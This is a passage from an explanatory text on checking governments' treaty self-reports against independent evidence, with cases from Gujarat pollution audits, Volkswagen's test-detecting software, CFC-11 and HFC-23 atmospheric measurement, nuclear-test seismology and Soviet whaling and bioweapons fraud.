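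In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (2015), Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons found that governments were more likely to submit reports under the torture convention if their neighbours did, if they were more committed to human rights and if they had the administrative capacity. Democracies, especially new ones, wrote better reports. A missing report can therefore mean that a government has something to hide, or that it has too few officials to write all the reports it owes. A full and responsive report is a better sign of good intentions than a punctual one, though it too depends partly on having competent staff.

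Their later study, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), linked participation in the committee's reviews to less torture. They think the reviews work through domestic politics. A state's report gives local organisations something to contradict in their own "shadow report", and the hearing brings press coverage and questions in parliament. If they are right, a dishonest report can be useful, as an insincere ratification can. But states choose whether to report, so screening is a problem here too, and the outcome measure is again a torture score.

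The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, so its members rely even more on what they tell one another. Since 1987 they have exchanged yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, on topics such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. The declarations are due by 15 April. For most of the exchange's history, fewer than half of the members took part. In the early 2020s participation rose to about 100 of some 185 members, and many of these let only other members read their declarations.

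A low submission rate may indicate little about who has weapons. Suppose that 5 of 185 members run secret programmes, and that four of the five submit declarations to avoid attention. Of the 180 honest members, 99 submit and 81, mostly small states with little to declare, do not. Violators then make up 3.9 percent of the states that submitted and 1.2 percent of those that did not. These numbers are invented, but the Soviet Union did take part in the exchange from its first year while running a large secret weapons programme.

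Lateness indicates even less, because a missed April deadline usually has an ordinary administrative cause. A change in what a state declares deserves more attention. If a state has declared the same military laboratory for ten years and then leaves it out, other members can ask why. But as with nuclear declarations, the form alone can't show whether it is complete.

### When the State Department changed its reports

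In August 2025 the State Department published its human rights reports for 2024, months later than usual and much shorter. It had dropped or cut back several subjects, including government corruption and discrimination against gay and transgender people. The department said it had removed repetition and kept to what the law requires.

Some of the department's judgements also changed. In its report for 2023, it listed credible reports of torture and arbitrary killings in El Salvador. In the next year's report, it found no credible reports of significant abuses there. It also said conditions had worsened in Britain, France and Germany, citing restrictions on speech. In November 2025 it told embassies to treat more policies as human rights infringements in the next reports, including state funding for abortion and medical gender transition for minors.

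A coder who follows the rules will carry these changes into the scores. The model can correct for some of them. If the department had become more lenient or more terse about every country alike, the thresholds for that year would shift and the estimates of conduct would be largely unaffected. But the thresholds vary by year and not by country, so if the department becomes more lenient towards one government and stricter towards another, the difference will appear in the estimates as a change in how those governments behave.

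Researchers can partly check the State Department's reports against Amnesty's. CIRI's rules gave Amnesty's reports precedence, and the Political Terror Scale scores the two sources separately. If El Salvador's State Department score for 2024 improves sharply and its Amnesty score does not, the most likely explanation is a change in the State Department's reporting rather than in El Salvador's prisons.

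## Experiments on reported and actual conduct

Few governments would agree to have their treaty obligations assigned at random, and even if they did, there are only about 200 states to divide into groups. The nearest causal evidence on whether reports match conduct comes from firms and local authorities, because regulators can change the rules for some of them and not for others. Researchers can also measure a factory's chimney emissions directly instead of scoring a report about them.

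### When the polluter hires the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and send the readings to the state's pollution control board. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit. Many auditors were presumably selling reports without taking all the measurements.

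*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the board, that tested a different arrangement. The sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants required to have this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

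| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, 35,000 to 52,500 in the second |
| Repeat measurements | None until the end of the second year | A random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |

Staff from independent engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, sampling the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year the results determined the auditors' pay. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Towards the end of that year the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors.

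Auditors in the ordinary system had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They had put 73 percent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat measurements, only 19 percent fell in that band and 59 percent were over the limit. These results rule out two innocent explanations for the cluster: that plants spent only enough on filters to get just under the limit, and that officials had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. The repeat measurements also included more very low readings than the audits did, so auditors had made some clean plants look dirtier than they were, probably because inventing an unremarkable number cost less than measuring a good one.

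The reform removed most of the false reports. The table below covers all the pollutants, with percentages calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

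About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, while the limit is 30. Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

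Pollution could fall without much more compliance because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and most of them stayed over the limit. Those plants reacted because the board punished the worst violations far more often. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. The pollution estimate is less certain than the reporting estimate because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

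The reform did nothing about plants that filed no audit. Roughly 30 percent failed to file in any given year under either system, although the penalty could be closure. Among the plants that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that some of the dirtiest plants under the ordinary system had avoided the audits.

The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives change what the auditor reports, but it does not isolate the effect of payment, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. They added an accuracy bonus a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. This suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. A higher fee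 by itself would probably have achieved little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. The same caution applies wherever the inspected party hires the inspector, as when AI companies pay or host their outside evaluators.

### Cleaner air on the days that count

Plants in Gujarat knew audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters properly just for that day. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, looked for this kind of timing in the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses air monitors to check whether each county meets national limits on particle pollution. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can eventually lose federal money for roads. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, so the agency let many sites monitor only every sixth day, at about half the cost. It publishes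 the monitoring dates a year at a time.

The six-day schedule works almost like an experiment, though nobody designed it as one, because it falls on a different weekday each time and neither the weather nor ordinary business follows it. Zou used 13 years of NASA satellite data, which provide estimates of particle pollution over each 10-by-10-kilometre square whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. In the areas around 1,193 sites on the schedule, pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

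Several checks support the idea that the schedule caused the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for other hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit attached. At 490 sites that stopped monitoring, the gap was 2.1 percent before the monitor closed and practically zero afterwards. Pollution then rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others, so someone had been reducing it on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days.

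The average difference was small, but it exceeded 7 percent when a county had most to lose because its fine-particle pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit. Zou detected no difference when pollution had been far below the limit.

It is less clear who was responsible. Local governments can issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. But Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, which seems too few to explain most of the gap. Counties with large gaps were more likely to have a concentration of wood-products factories. These factories run at about 60 percent of capacity and could postpone work for a day, which a coal-fired power station cannot easily do. This fits deliberate timing by industry, but Zou did not observe any factory changing its hours.

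Predictable checks can invite conduct timed to them, as the inspection game implies, but they do not always do so. Some monitors ran every third day on an equally public calendar, and the gap around them was less than 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Polluters may find it too expensive to cut emissions that often. Zou considers random dates but doubts that they would stay secret, because field staff need advance notice and local governments may be helping the polluters. He has more confidence in monitors that run more often or continuously.

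An official who controls the monitor can also choose not to run it. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 American monitors for gaps that coincided with local pollution alerts. One in Jersey City took samples 33 percent less often on alert days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern. These cases are probably closer to a state's reports on itself than the Gujarat audits are, because the authority that would suffer from a bad reading also collects the readings.

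### The same car in the laboratory and on the road

Volkswagen sold cars whose software could detect when a test was under way, which went further than timing its conduct to a calendar. The discovery began when a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five Californian routes, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle on rollers in a laboratory run by the state's air regulator.

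In laboratory tests, two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, below the limit of about 0.043 grams. On the road, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The engineers called them Vehicles A and B, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both as Volkswagens. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the road tests began with warm engines, while the official laboratory cycle includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions.

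These results did not prove cheating. The third car met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three vehicles. The Congressional Research Service credits the university's researchers with alerting the EPA and the Californian regulator. When the two agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The software detected a test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving it weakened the emission controls, and EPA's *Learn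 About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions at up to 40 times the standard.

The Volkswagen case shows a limit of the Gujarat result. The Californian laboratory did not depend on Volkswagen for business and measured the cars accurately, yet it found them clean. Making the checker independent solves the problem of dishonest checking, but it does not help when the party under inspection knows exactly what the test looks like and can behave well until it ends.

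The engineering colleges, the satellite and the portable instruments each revealed a gap because they measured nearly the same thing as the official check, but at a time or place the polluter had not prepared for. A second measurement seems to be the most dependable of the remedies, but it can show that two readings disagree without showing why. Regulators needed an admission from Volkswagen to settle that question. A second measurement may also lose its independence. Duflo and colleagues tested their reform for only two years, and they warn that the staff who repeated the measurements might in time have begun to collude with the auditors. In all of these cases someone looked and found a gap, so they can't show how often official readings are false in general.

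### Where states differ from factories

All these polluters faced an authority that could punish them. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion over some 590,000 cars sold in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. No regulator can impose comparable penalties on a government that breaks a treaty. Other states may retaliate, but they have to agree on what happened and be willing to accept the harm to themselves.

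The fall in pollution in Gujarat is therefore the result least likely to carry over to a treaty, because it came from the plants that the board was most likely to punish. A treaty with better inspectors but no penalties might produce accurate reports of unchanged conduct. The effect on reporting is more likely to carry over, because it depended on who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Treaty members can arrange those things among themselves, and a jointly funded inspectorate is already paid in much the same way as Gujarat's auditors, who were paid from a central fund.

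Even the reporting result needs some caution. Plants in the reformed system had to use their assigned auditor, whereas a state under nuclear safeguards can object to particular inspectors, and any state can refuse to join an agreement that would let inspectors in. The reform also did not eliminate false reports. A 5-point gap is a great improvement across hundreds of textile mills, but a single false declaration could hide a bomb programme.

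States can also prevent the second measurement, because inspectors need the consent of the government they are checking to repeat a reading inside a military laboratory. The West Virginia engineers could test Volkswagen's cars on public roads without the company's permission. Zou's satellite measurements required no consent either, but they could only cover substances in the open air.

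## Checking declarations against independent measurement

Some activities that treaties regulate leave traces outside the country where they happen. A banned gas drifts across the sea to a neighbour's instruments, and an underground explosion shakes the ground hundreds of kilometres away. Scientists can estimate the activity from such traces and compare the estimate with what the state declares, much as the West Virginia engineers compared Volkswagen's cars on the road with their laboratory results. Unlike those engineers, who measured emissions at the exhaust pipe, the scientists have to work backwards from a faint signal, and errors can enter at every step.

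### From a concentration to a tonnage

For a gas that survives in the air for decades, such as the ozone-destroying refrigerant and foaming agent CFC-11, a global estimate is mostly bookkeeping. Stations on remote coasts and mountains measure the concentration, which gives the total amount in the atmosphere, *B*. Sunlight high in the atmosphere slowly destroys the gas, which has an average lifetime of τ. The year's emissions must equal the amount destroyed plus the change in the total:

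$$E=\frac{B}{\tau}+\frac{\Delta B}{\Delta t}$$

The atmosphere held about 5.8 million tonnes of CFC-11 around 2010. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 101,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes a year, people must have been releasing about 51,000 tonnes a year.

Nobody knows the lifetime exactly. If it were 52 years, the same readings would imply emissions of about 62,000 tonnes. But an error in the lifetime would shift the estimate for every year by a similar amount, so scientists know the change in emissions better than the level. Changes in the winds are a bigger problem for detecting a change in emissions. If air circulates more slowly between the surface and the stratosphere, less of the gas reaches the sunlight that destroys it, and the concentration at the surface can stop falling even if emissions have not risen.

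To identify which country the gas came from, scientists need stations close to the sources. They subtract the clean background from each reading, then use a weather model to trace where the air had been over the previous days. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes this as simulating how pollution plumes travel through the atmosphere. The model calculates how much a tonne released in each area would have added to each reading. A computer then searches for the emissions that best reproduce all the readings together.

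Suppose the wind reaches a station from two provinces on Monday and from only the second on Tuesday. The model calculates that every 1,000 tonnes a year from the first province adds 2 parts per trillion to Monday's reading, and that every 1,000 tonnes from the second adds 1 part per trillion on both days. If the readings are 9 and 3 parts per trillion above the background, each province emits 3,000 tonnes a year. But if the first province's plume spread out more than in the model, and 1,000 tonnes added only 1.5 parts per trillion, that province would be emitting 4,000 tonnes.

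Real calculations use thousands of readings, which reduces the effect of random errors but not of a systematic error in the wind data. They also usually start from a guess about where emissions occur. For areas from which the wind rarely carries air to a station, the result stays close to that guess.

### CFC-11 and the production nobody reported

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required CFC production to end worldwide by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked CFC-11, but this stock, known as the bank, was shrinking. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that its concentration in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then about half as fast. By the bookkeeping method, emissions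 averaged 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 in 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000. Each range is one standard deviation, so the true figure has roughly a one-in-three chance of being outside it.

The paper considered innocent explanations for the rise. Changes in the winds might account for as much as half of it, but not all. In simulations with constant emissions, the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres did not grow, whereas the measured difference grew by 50 percent. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 also began to rise and fall together with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Leaks from the bank of CFC-11 in old products were an unlikely source, because those products would have had to release their gas at twice the earlier rate. Emissions from demolished buildings should also have appeared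 first in rich countries, but American emissions were falling. The remaining explanation was new production, which no government had reported.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues used stations on islands in South Korea and Japan to find the source. They estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and made up at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They found no significant increase anywhere else they had data, but much of the world has no station close enough to detect one. A separate analysis of air samples from Taiwan, presented by Adcock, also found the best match with east China, although the correlation was only about 0.5.

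Atmospheric data could not show who was using CFC-11 or why. A private group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, bought chemical samples online and found CFC-11 in mixtures for making rigid foam. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, recounts the group's explanation that stricter building standards and the phase-out of a legal substitute had raised the substitute's price, so foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11. The group estimated China's emissions at 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes a year, which is consistent with the atmospheric estimates.

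At a meeting of the treaty's members in July 2018, China's delegation praised the scientists' article but initially denounced the private group's report as baseless accusations from unreliable sources. It also suggested that scientists could informally tell the governments concerned before publishing. Such a warning might have stopped the emissions sooner, but it would also have let a government clean up before its treaty partners learned of the emissions.

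Between August and October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and also found two production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the chemical. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production* cites a letter in which the Chinese embassy in London conceded that, of the 19 foam makers the agency had named, one had CFC-11 and six were still under investigation. In November China told the other members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It later ran a second inspection campaign with portable detectors and offered rewards to informants. By September 2019 it had trained 370 local enforcement officers, according to a meeting document published by UNEP, the United Nations environment agency. It raised its penalties in 2024.

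Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) reported in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019. The table gives their estimates, corrected for changes in the winds, beside separate estimates for eastern China.

| Emissions, thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | Years of high emissions | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 69 ± 10 (2014–2018) | 52 ± 10 |
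| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | about 15 (2014–2017) | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

The global ranges are wide mostly because the gas's lifetime is uncertain, which is why the fall is better established than any of the levels. Emissions had returned to their earlier level before the pandemic, so factory closures during it cannot explain the fall. Montzka and colleagues think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably explains it. However, eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, began to fall one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the first article appeared in May 2018.

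Whether China knowingly filed false reports is less clear. Its government may have believed that production was zero, since the foam industry consists of many small firms and officials had no reason to test for a chemical that had disappeared from the market. But the authorities knew something of the problem. According to official figures in China Daily, they had dealt with 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018. The 29.9 tonnes found in 2018 is also hard to reconcile with the atmospheric data, because it is less than half a percent of the extra gas that eastern China was emitting in a year. Either inspectors missed most of the production or most of it had stopped before they came. In both cases, the government could have been negligent without lying, and local officials could still have known.

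The measurements also did not show how much CFC-11 the factories had made, although the treaty bans production. Most of the gas stays in the foam and escapes over decades. Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018, and the resulting addition to the bank (the gas still held in products) at 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes in total. The air samples were therefore strong evidence of a violation, but they left the total uncertain by a factor of eight.

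The research institute CIRES called this the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol, and quoted Montzka as saying that the treaty had apparently passed a major test. That seems fair about the outcome, but scientists and a private group found the problem, rather than the treaty's own reporting system. Yang notes that China avoided any formal finding against it, and that in 2024 the treaty's members approved $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations.

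### HFC-23, from carbon credits to missing reductions

HFC-23 is a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. In the 2000s, under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could burn the gas and sell carbon credits for the emissions they avoided. Each tonne burned earned about 11,700 credits.

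Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and can run the process so that the waste gas, HFC-23, amounts to either 1.5 or 3 percent of this. Careful operation leaves 150 tonnes to burn, and careless operation leaves 300. At 10 euros a credit, the extra 150 tonnes earn about 17.5 million euros and cost a small fraction of that to burn. As Yang describes it, the scheme gave producers a reason to make HFC-23 intentionally so that they could destroy it for credits. An auditor who checked whether the factory had burned the gas it claimed to have burned would find nothing wrong. The claim would be false only in implying that the factory would otherwise have released all that gas.

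The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013, and factories lost most of their reason to burn the gas. China then began to subsidise destruction, and in 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy the gas at their own expense. Based on what the two countries reported, global emissions should have fallen by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. In 2020, Kieran Stanley and colleagues compared this expected fall with air measurements and found that emissions had risen, reaching a record 15,900 ± 900 tonnes in 2018. They concluded that the reported reductions had probably not fully happened, or that somebody was making a large amount of HCFC-22 without reporting it.

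This gap did not breach the Montreal Protocol at the time. The protocol's members had adopted an amendment requiring them to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, but China and India joined the amendment only in 2021. Emissions stayed high afterwards. In 2024 Ben Adam and colleagues estimated that emissions had peaked at 17,300 ± 800 tonnes in 2019 and fallen to 14,000 ± 900 tonnes by 2023, still about five times what governments had reported for 2021. Eastern China's emissions were also well above its reported figures, and other known sources of HFC-23 could explain only a small part of the difference.

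Ignorance is a less convincing excuse here than it was for CFC-11. Foam makers are numerous and small, but Yang writes that China's production of ozone-depleting substances, which include HCFC-22, is concentrated in about 50 companies with quotas and frequent inspections. The government could measure these companies' emissions by putting instruments on their chimneys. Independent measurements still cannot show whether emissions come from a factory that switches off its incinerator or an unregistered one that never had any. In October 2024, the treaty's members discussed the emissions. The United States proposed a decision, China responded with its own draft, and the members agreed on a compromise.

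### Honest errors in national inventories

Governments also report their greenhouse gas emissions under the United Nations climate convention, and a large gap between these reports and independent estimates often results from honest error. Most countries estimate their methane emissions rather than measure them. They count gas wells, kilometres of pipeline, cattle and landfills, and multiply each count by a standard emission factor. The International Energy Agency uses satellite detections and measurement campaigns in its own estimates. Its *Global Methane Tracker 2025* put methane emissions from the energy sector about 80 percent above the total that governments reported.

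Much of that gap could exist without anyone lying. A few large leaks can account for much of an oilfield's emissions, and an emission factor based on a small sample of well-maintained equipment will miss them. Some countries' latest reports are also years out of date. The independent estimate has errors too, because satellites measure methane poorly through cloud and over water, and methane from a gas field can mix with methane from a nearby wetland or coal mine.

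The direction of an error can help distinguish a mistake from deception. British scientists found that the UK was emitting less HFC-134a, a refrigerant used in car air conditioners, than it had reported in its inventory, and the government revised its method. Nobody gains by exaggerating such emissions, so this was almost certainly a mistake. An error that always favours the reporting country is more suspicious, though the country may simply have neglected to look for leaks that would embarrass it.

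When the gap opened, and what the government did after learning of it, can also help explain the gap. A poor emission factor should produce a similar gap year after year in every country that uses it. A gap that opens in one country just as compliance becomes expensive, as with CFC-11, needs another explanation. In that case the cause was probably cheating by firms, and a government that doesn't know about such cheating can file false reports unintentionally. Evidence that a government deliberately reported false figures would have to come from inside the government, or from its continuing to file a figure it had accepted was wrong.

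### Listening for nuclear tests

The 1963 treaty left out underground nuclear tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans them too, whatever their size. It had still not entered into force in September 2026, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international group of doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons. Its monitoring network is nevertheless operating, run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The full plan has 321 stations. The largest group records waves in the ground, and others detect sound in the oceans and the air or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

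Seismologists locate an event from the times at which its waves reach different stations. They compare types of waves to help tell whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compression waves, while in an earthquake rock slides along a fault and produces relatively more sideways motion. This comparison can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Only radioactive material can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, and a deep, well-sealed test may release none.

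Smaller explosions are harder to identify. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, says the network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test down to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about one-thirtieth the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Below that, a station may still record a tremor, but no one may be able to tell what caused it. The treaty bans tests in that range too.

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a test in that range on 22 June 2020. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away, at China's Lop Nor test site. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything but "a singular explosion", and that the data fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake.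 NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports that another official, Thomas DiNanno, said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of its energy passes into the rock.

Floyd confirmed that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. But in a statement quoted in Vesti Kavkaza's *China rejects US claims of nuclear testing*, he said that both were far below the 500-tonne level and that the data alone did not allow a confident judgement about their cause. China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to create excuses for new American tests.

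A rough calculation shows how little the size of the tremor can settle. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists commonly relate the magnitude *m* to the yield *Y*, in thousands of tonnes of TNT, by

$$m=4.45+0.75\,\log_{10}Y$$

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes. But in a 1966 American experiment in a salt cavern, decoupling weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. If China had achieved the same reduction, the tremor could have come from an explosion of nearly 400 tonnes. Both numbers are rough, because the formula is based on much larger tests and a cavern that effective would be difficult to dig in hard rock. The 500-tonne limit also assumes no decoupling, so a well-hidden test could exceed it without being identified.

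Decoupling makes the American claim possible but harder to test, because a hidden nuclear test, a small blast and a minor earthquake could each produce a faint signal. As after a clean inspection, governments that agree on the readings can still disagree about China, depending on how likely they thought a secret test was beforehand. Yeaw said he had looked at additional data, which may be much stronger, but other governments cannot weigh evidence they have not seen. For very small tests, the network can confirm neither the accusation nor IPPNW's statement that all the treaty's signatories are complying with it.

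Inspectors with drills and radiation detectors might find out what happened at Lop Nor, even years later. The treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Until then, governments can try to improve their monitoring from a distance. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Because the scientists know the size, time and place of the blast, they can check their methods against it. Seismologists in other countries cannot tell from the seismic waves alone that the explosion was chemical.

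## Violations reconstructed from defectors, archives and late inspections

Seismic data could not establish what happened at Lop Nor, and the people who know what happened there work for the government under suspicion. In a few older disputes, such people eventually talked or their papers got out, after a scientist defected, an army lost a war, a regime fell or an archive opened. Outsiders could then compare what a state had signed and declared with what it had done.

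Defectors, archives and late inspections provide the most detailed evidence of hidden violations, but that evidence is badly skewed. It covers only violations that eventually came out, so it cannot show how common cheating is. Most of the known cases also come from governments that collapsed or lost a war, so secret programmes in stable countries that have not been invaded may be missing altogether.

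The delays in known cases are also misleadingly short. Suppose that a secret violation has a 4 percent chance of exposure each year, which makes the average delay 25 years. Of the violations that began 16 years ago, 48 percent would be public by now, exposed after an average of seven or eight years. A historian who averaged only those cases would underestimate the delay by a factor of about three.

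### Two sets of catch figures

The Soviet Union belonged to the whaling convention from the start, sat on its commission and filed catch figures every season. From 1948 its fleets also killed protected species, undersized whales and nursing mothers. Officials sent false figures abroad while keeping the true ones for their own ministry. The fleets broke the rules because crews earned bonuses for meeting the state plan's output targets. Crews often threw away much of the carcass.

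The biologist Alexei Yablokov, who had advised President Yeltsin, disclosed the fraud in 1993, 45 years after it began. Scientists who had sailed with the fleets then published the real numbers. One of them, Dmitri Tormosov, had kept catch records in his potato cellar. The table gives rounded Southern Hemisphere figures from the first reconstruction.

| Species | Reported catch | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
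| Humpback whale | 2,700 | 48,500 |
| Right whale | 4 | 3,200 |
| Sei whale | 33,000 | 50,000 |
| Fin whale | 53,000 | 45,000 |

Fin whales, in the last row, are the exception, because the fleets claimed about 8,000 more than they killed. Fin whales were legal to catch, so the invented catches presumably helped to explain oil and meat that came from protected animals. The invented catches also narrowed the overall gap between reported and actual catches of these four species from about 66,000 whales to about 58,000. Later estimates put the Soviet catch across all oceans at about 534,000 whales, about 180,000 of them unreported.

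Humpbacks off Australia and New Zealand collapsed in the early 1960s, much faster than the reported catches could explain. This gave other countries a clue, but nobody outside the fleets could check what the factory ships were processing. Norway had proposed foreign observers in 1955, but the commission's members did not put them aboard until 1972. Most of the illegal whaling stopped soon afterwards. The timing suggests that it had continued because outsiders lacked access to the ships, although by then there were also far fewer whales left to catch.

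### A biological weapons programme under a ban

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies. It took part in the yearly declarations from when they began in 1987. Over the same period it built a network of institutes, known as Biopreparat, that worked openly on vaccines and secretly on weapons. Together with the military's laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

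In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but several respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and Soviet doctors presented it to audiences in the United States in 1988.

One of those scientists, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, went to Sverdlovsk with a team after the Soviet collapse. They worked out where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran from the laboratory in the direction the wind blew on 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. Contaminated meat sold around the city would not have produced this pattern, so the evidence against that explanation is about as good as such evidence gets. Gathering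 it required interviews with families, which no foreigner could have conducted in 1979.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the weapons programme, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. The British and American governments believed him but raised the matter with Moscow privately, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 their experts visited four sites and saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols. Their hosts said the equipment was for vaccines and defence. The experts were not convinced, but they could not prove otherwise because much of the equipment suits both permitted work and weapons work.

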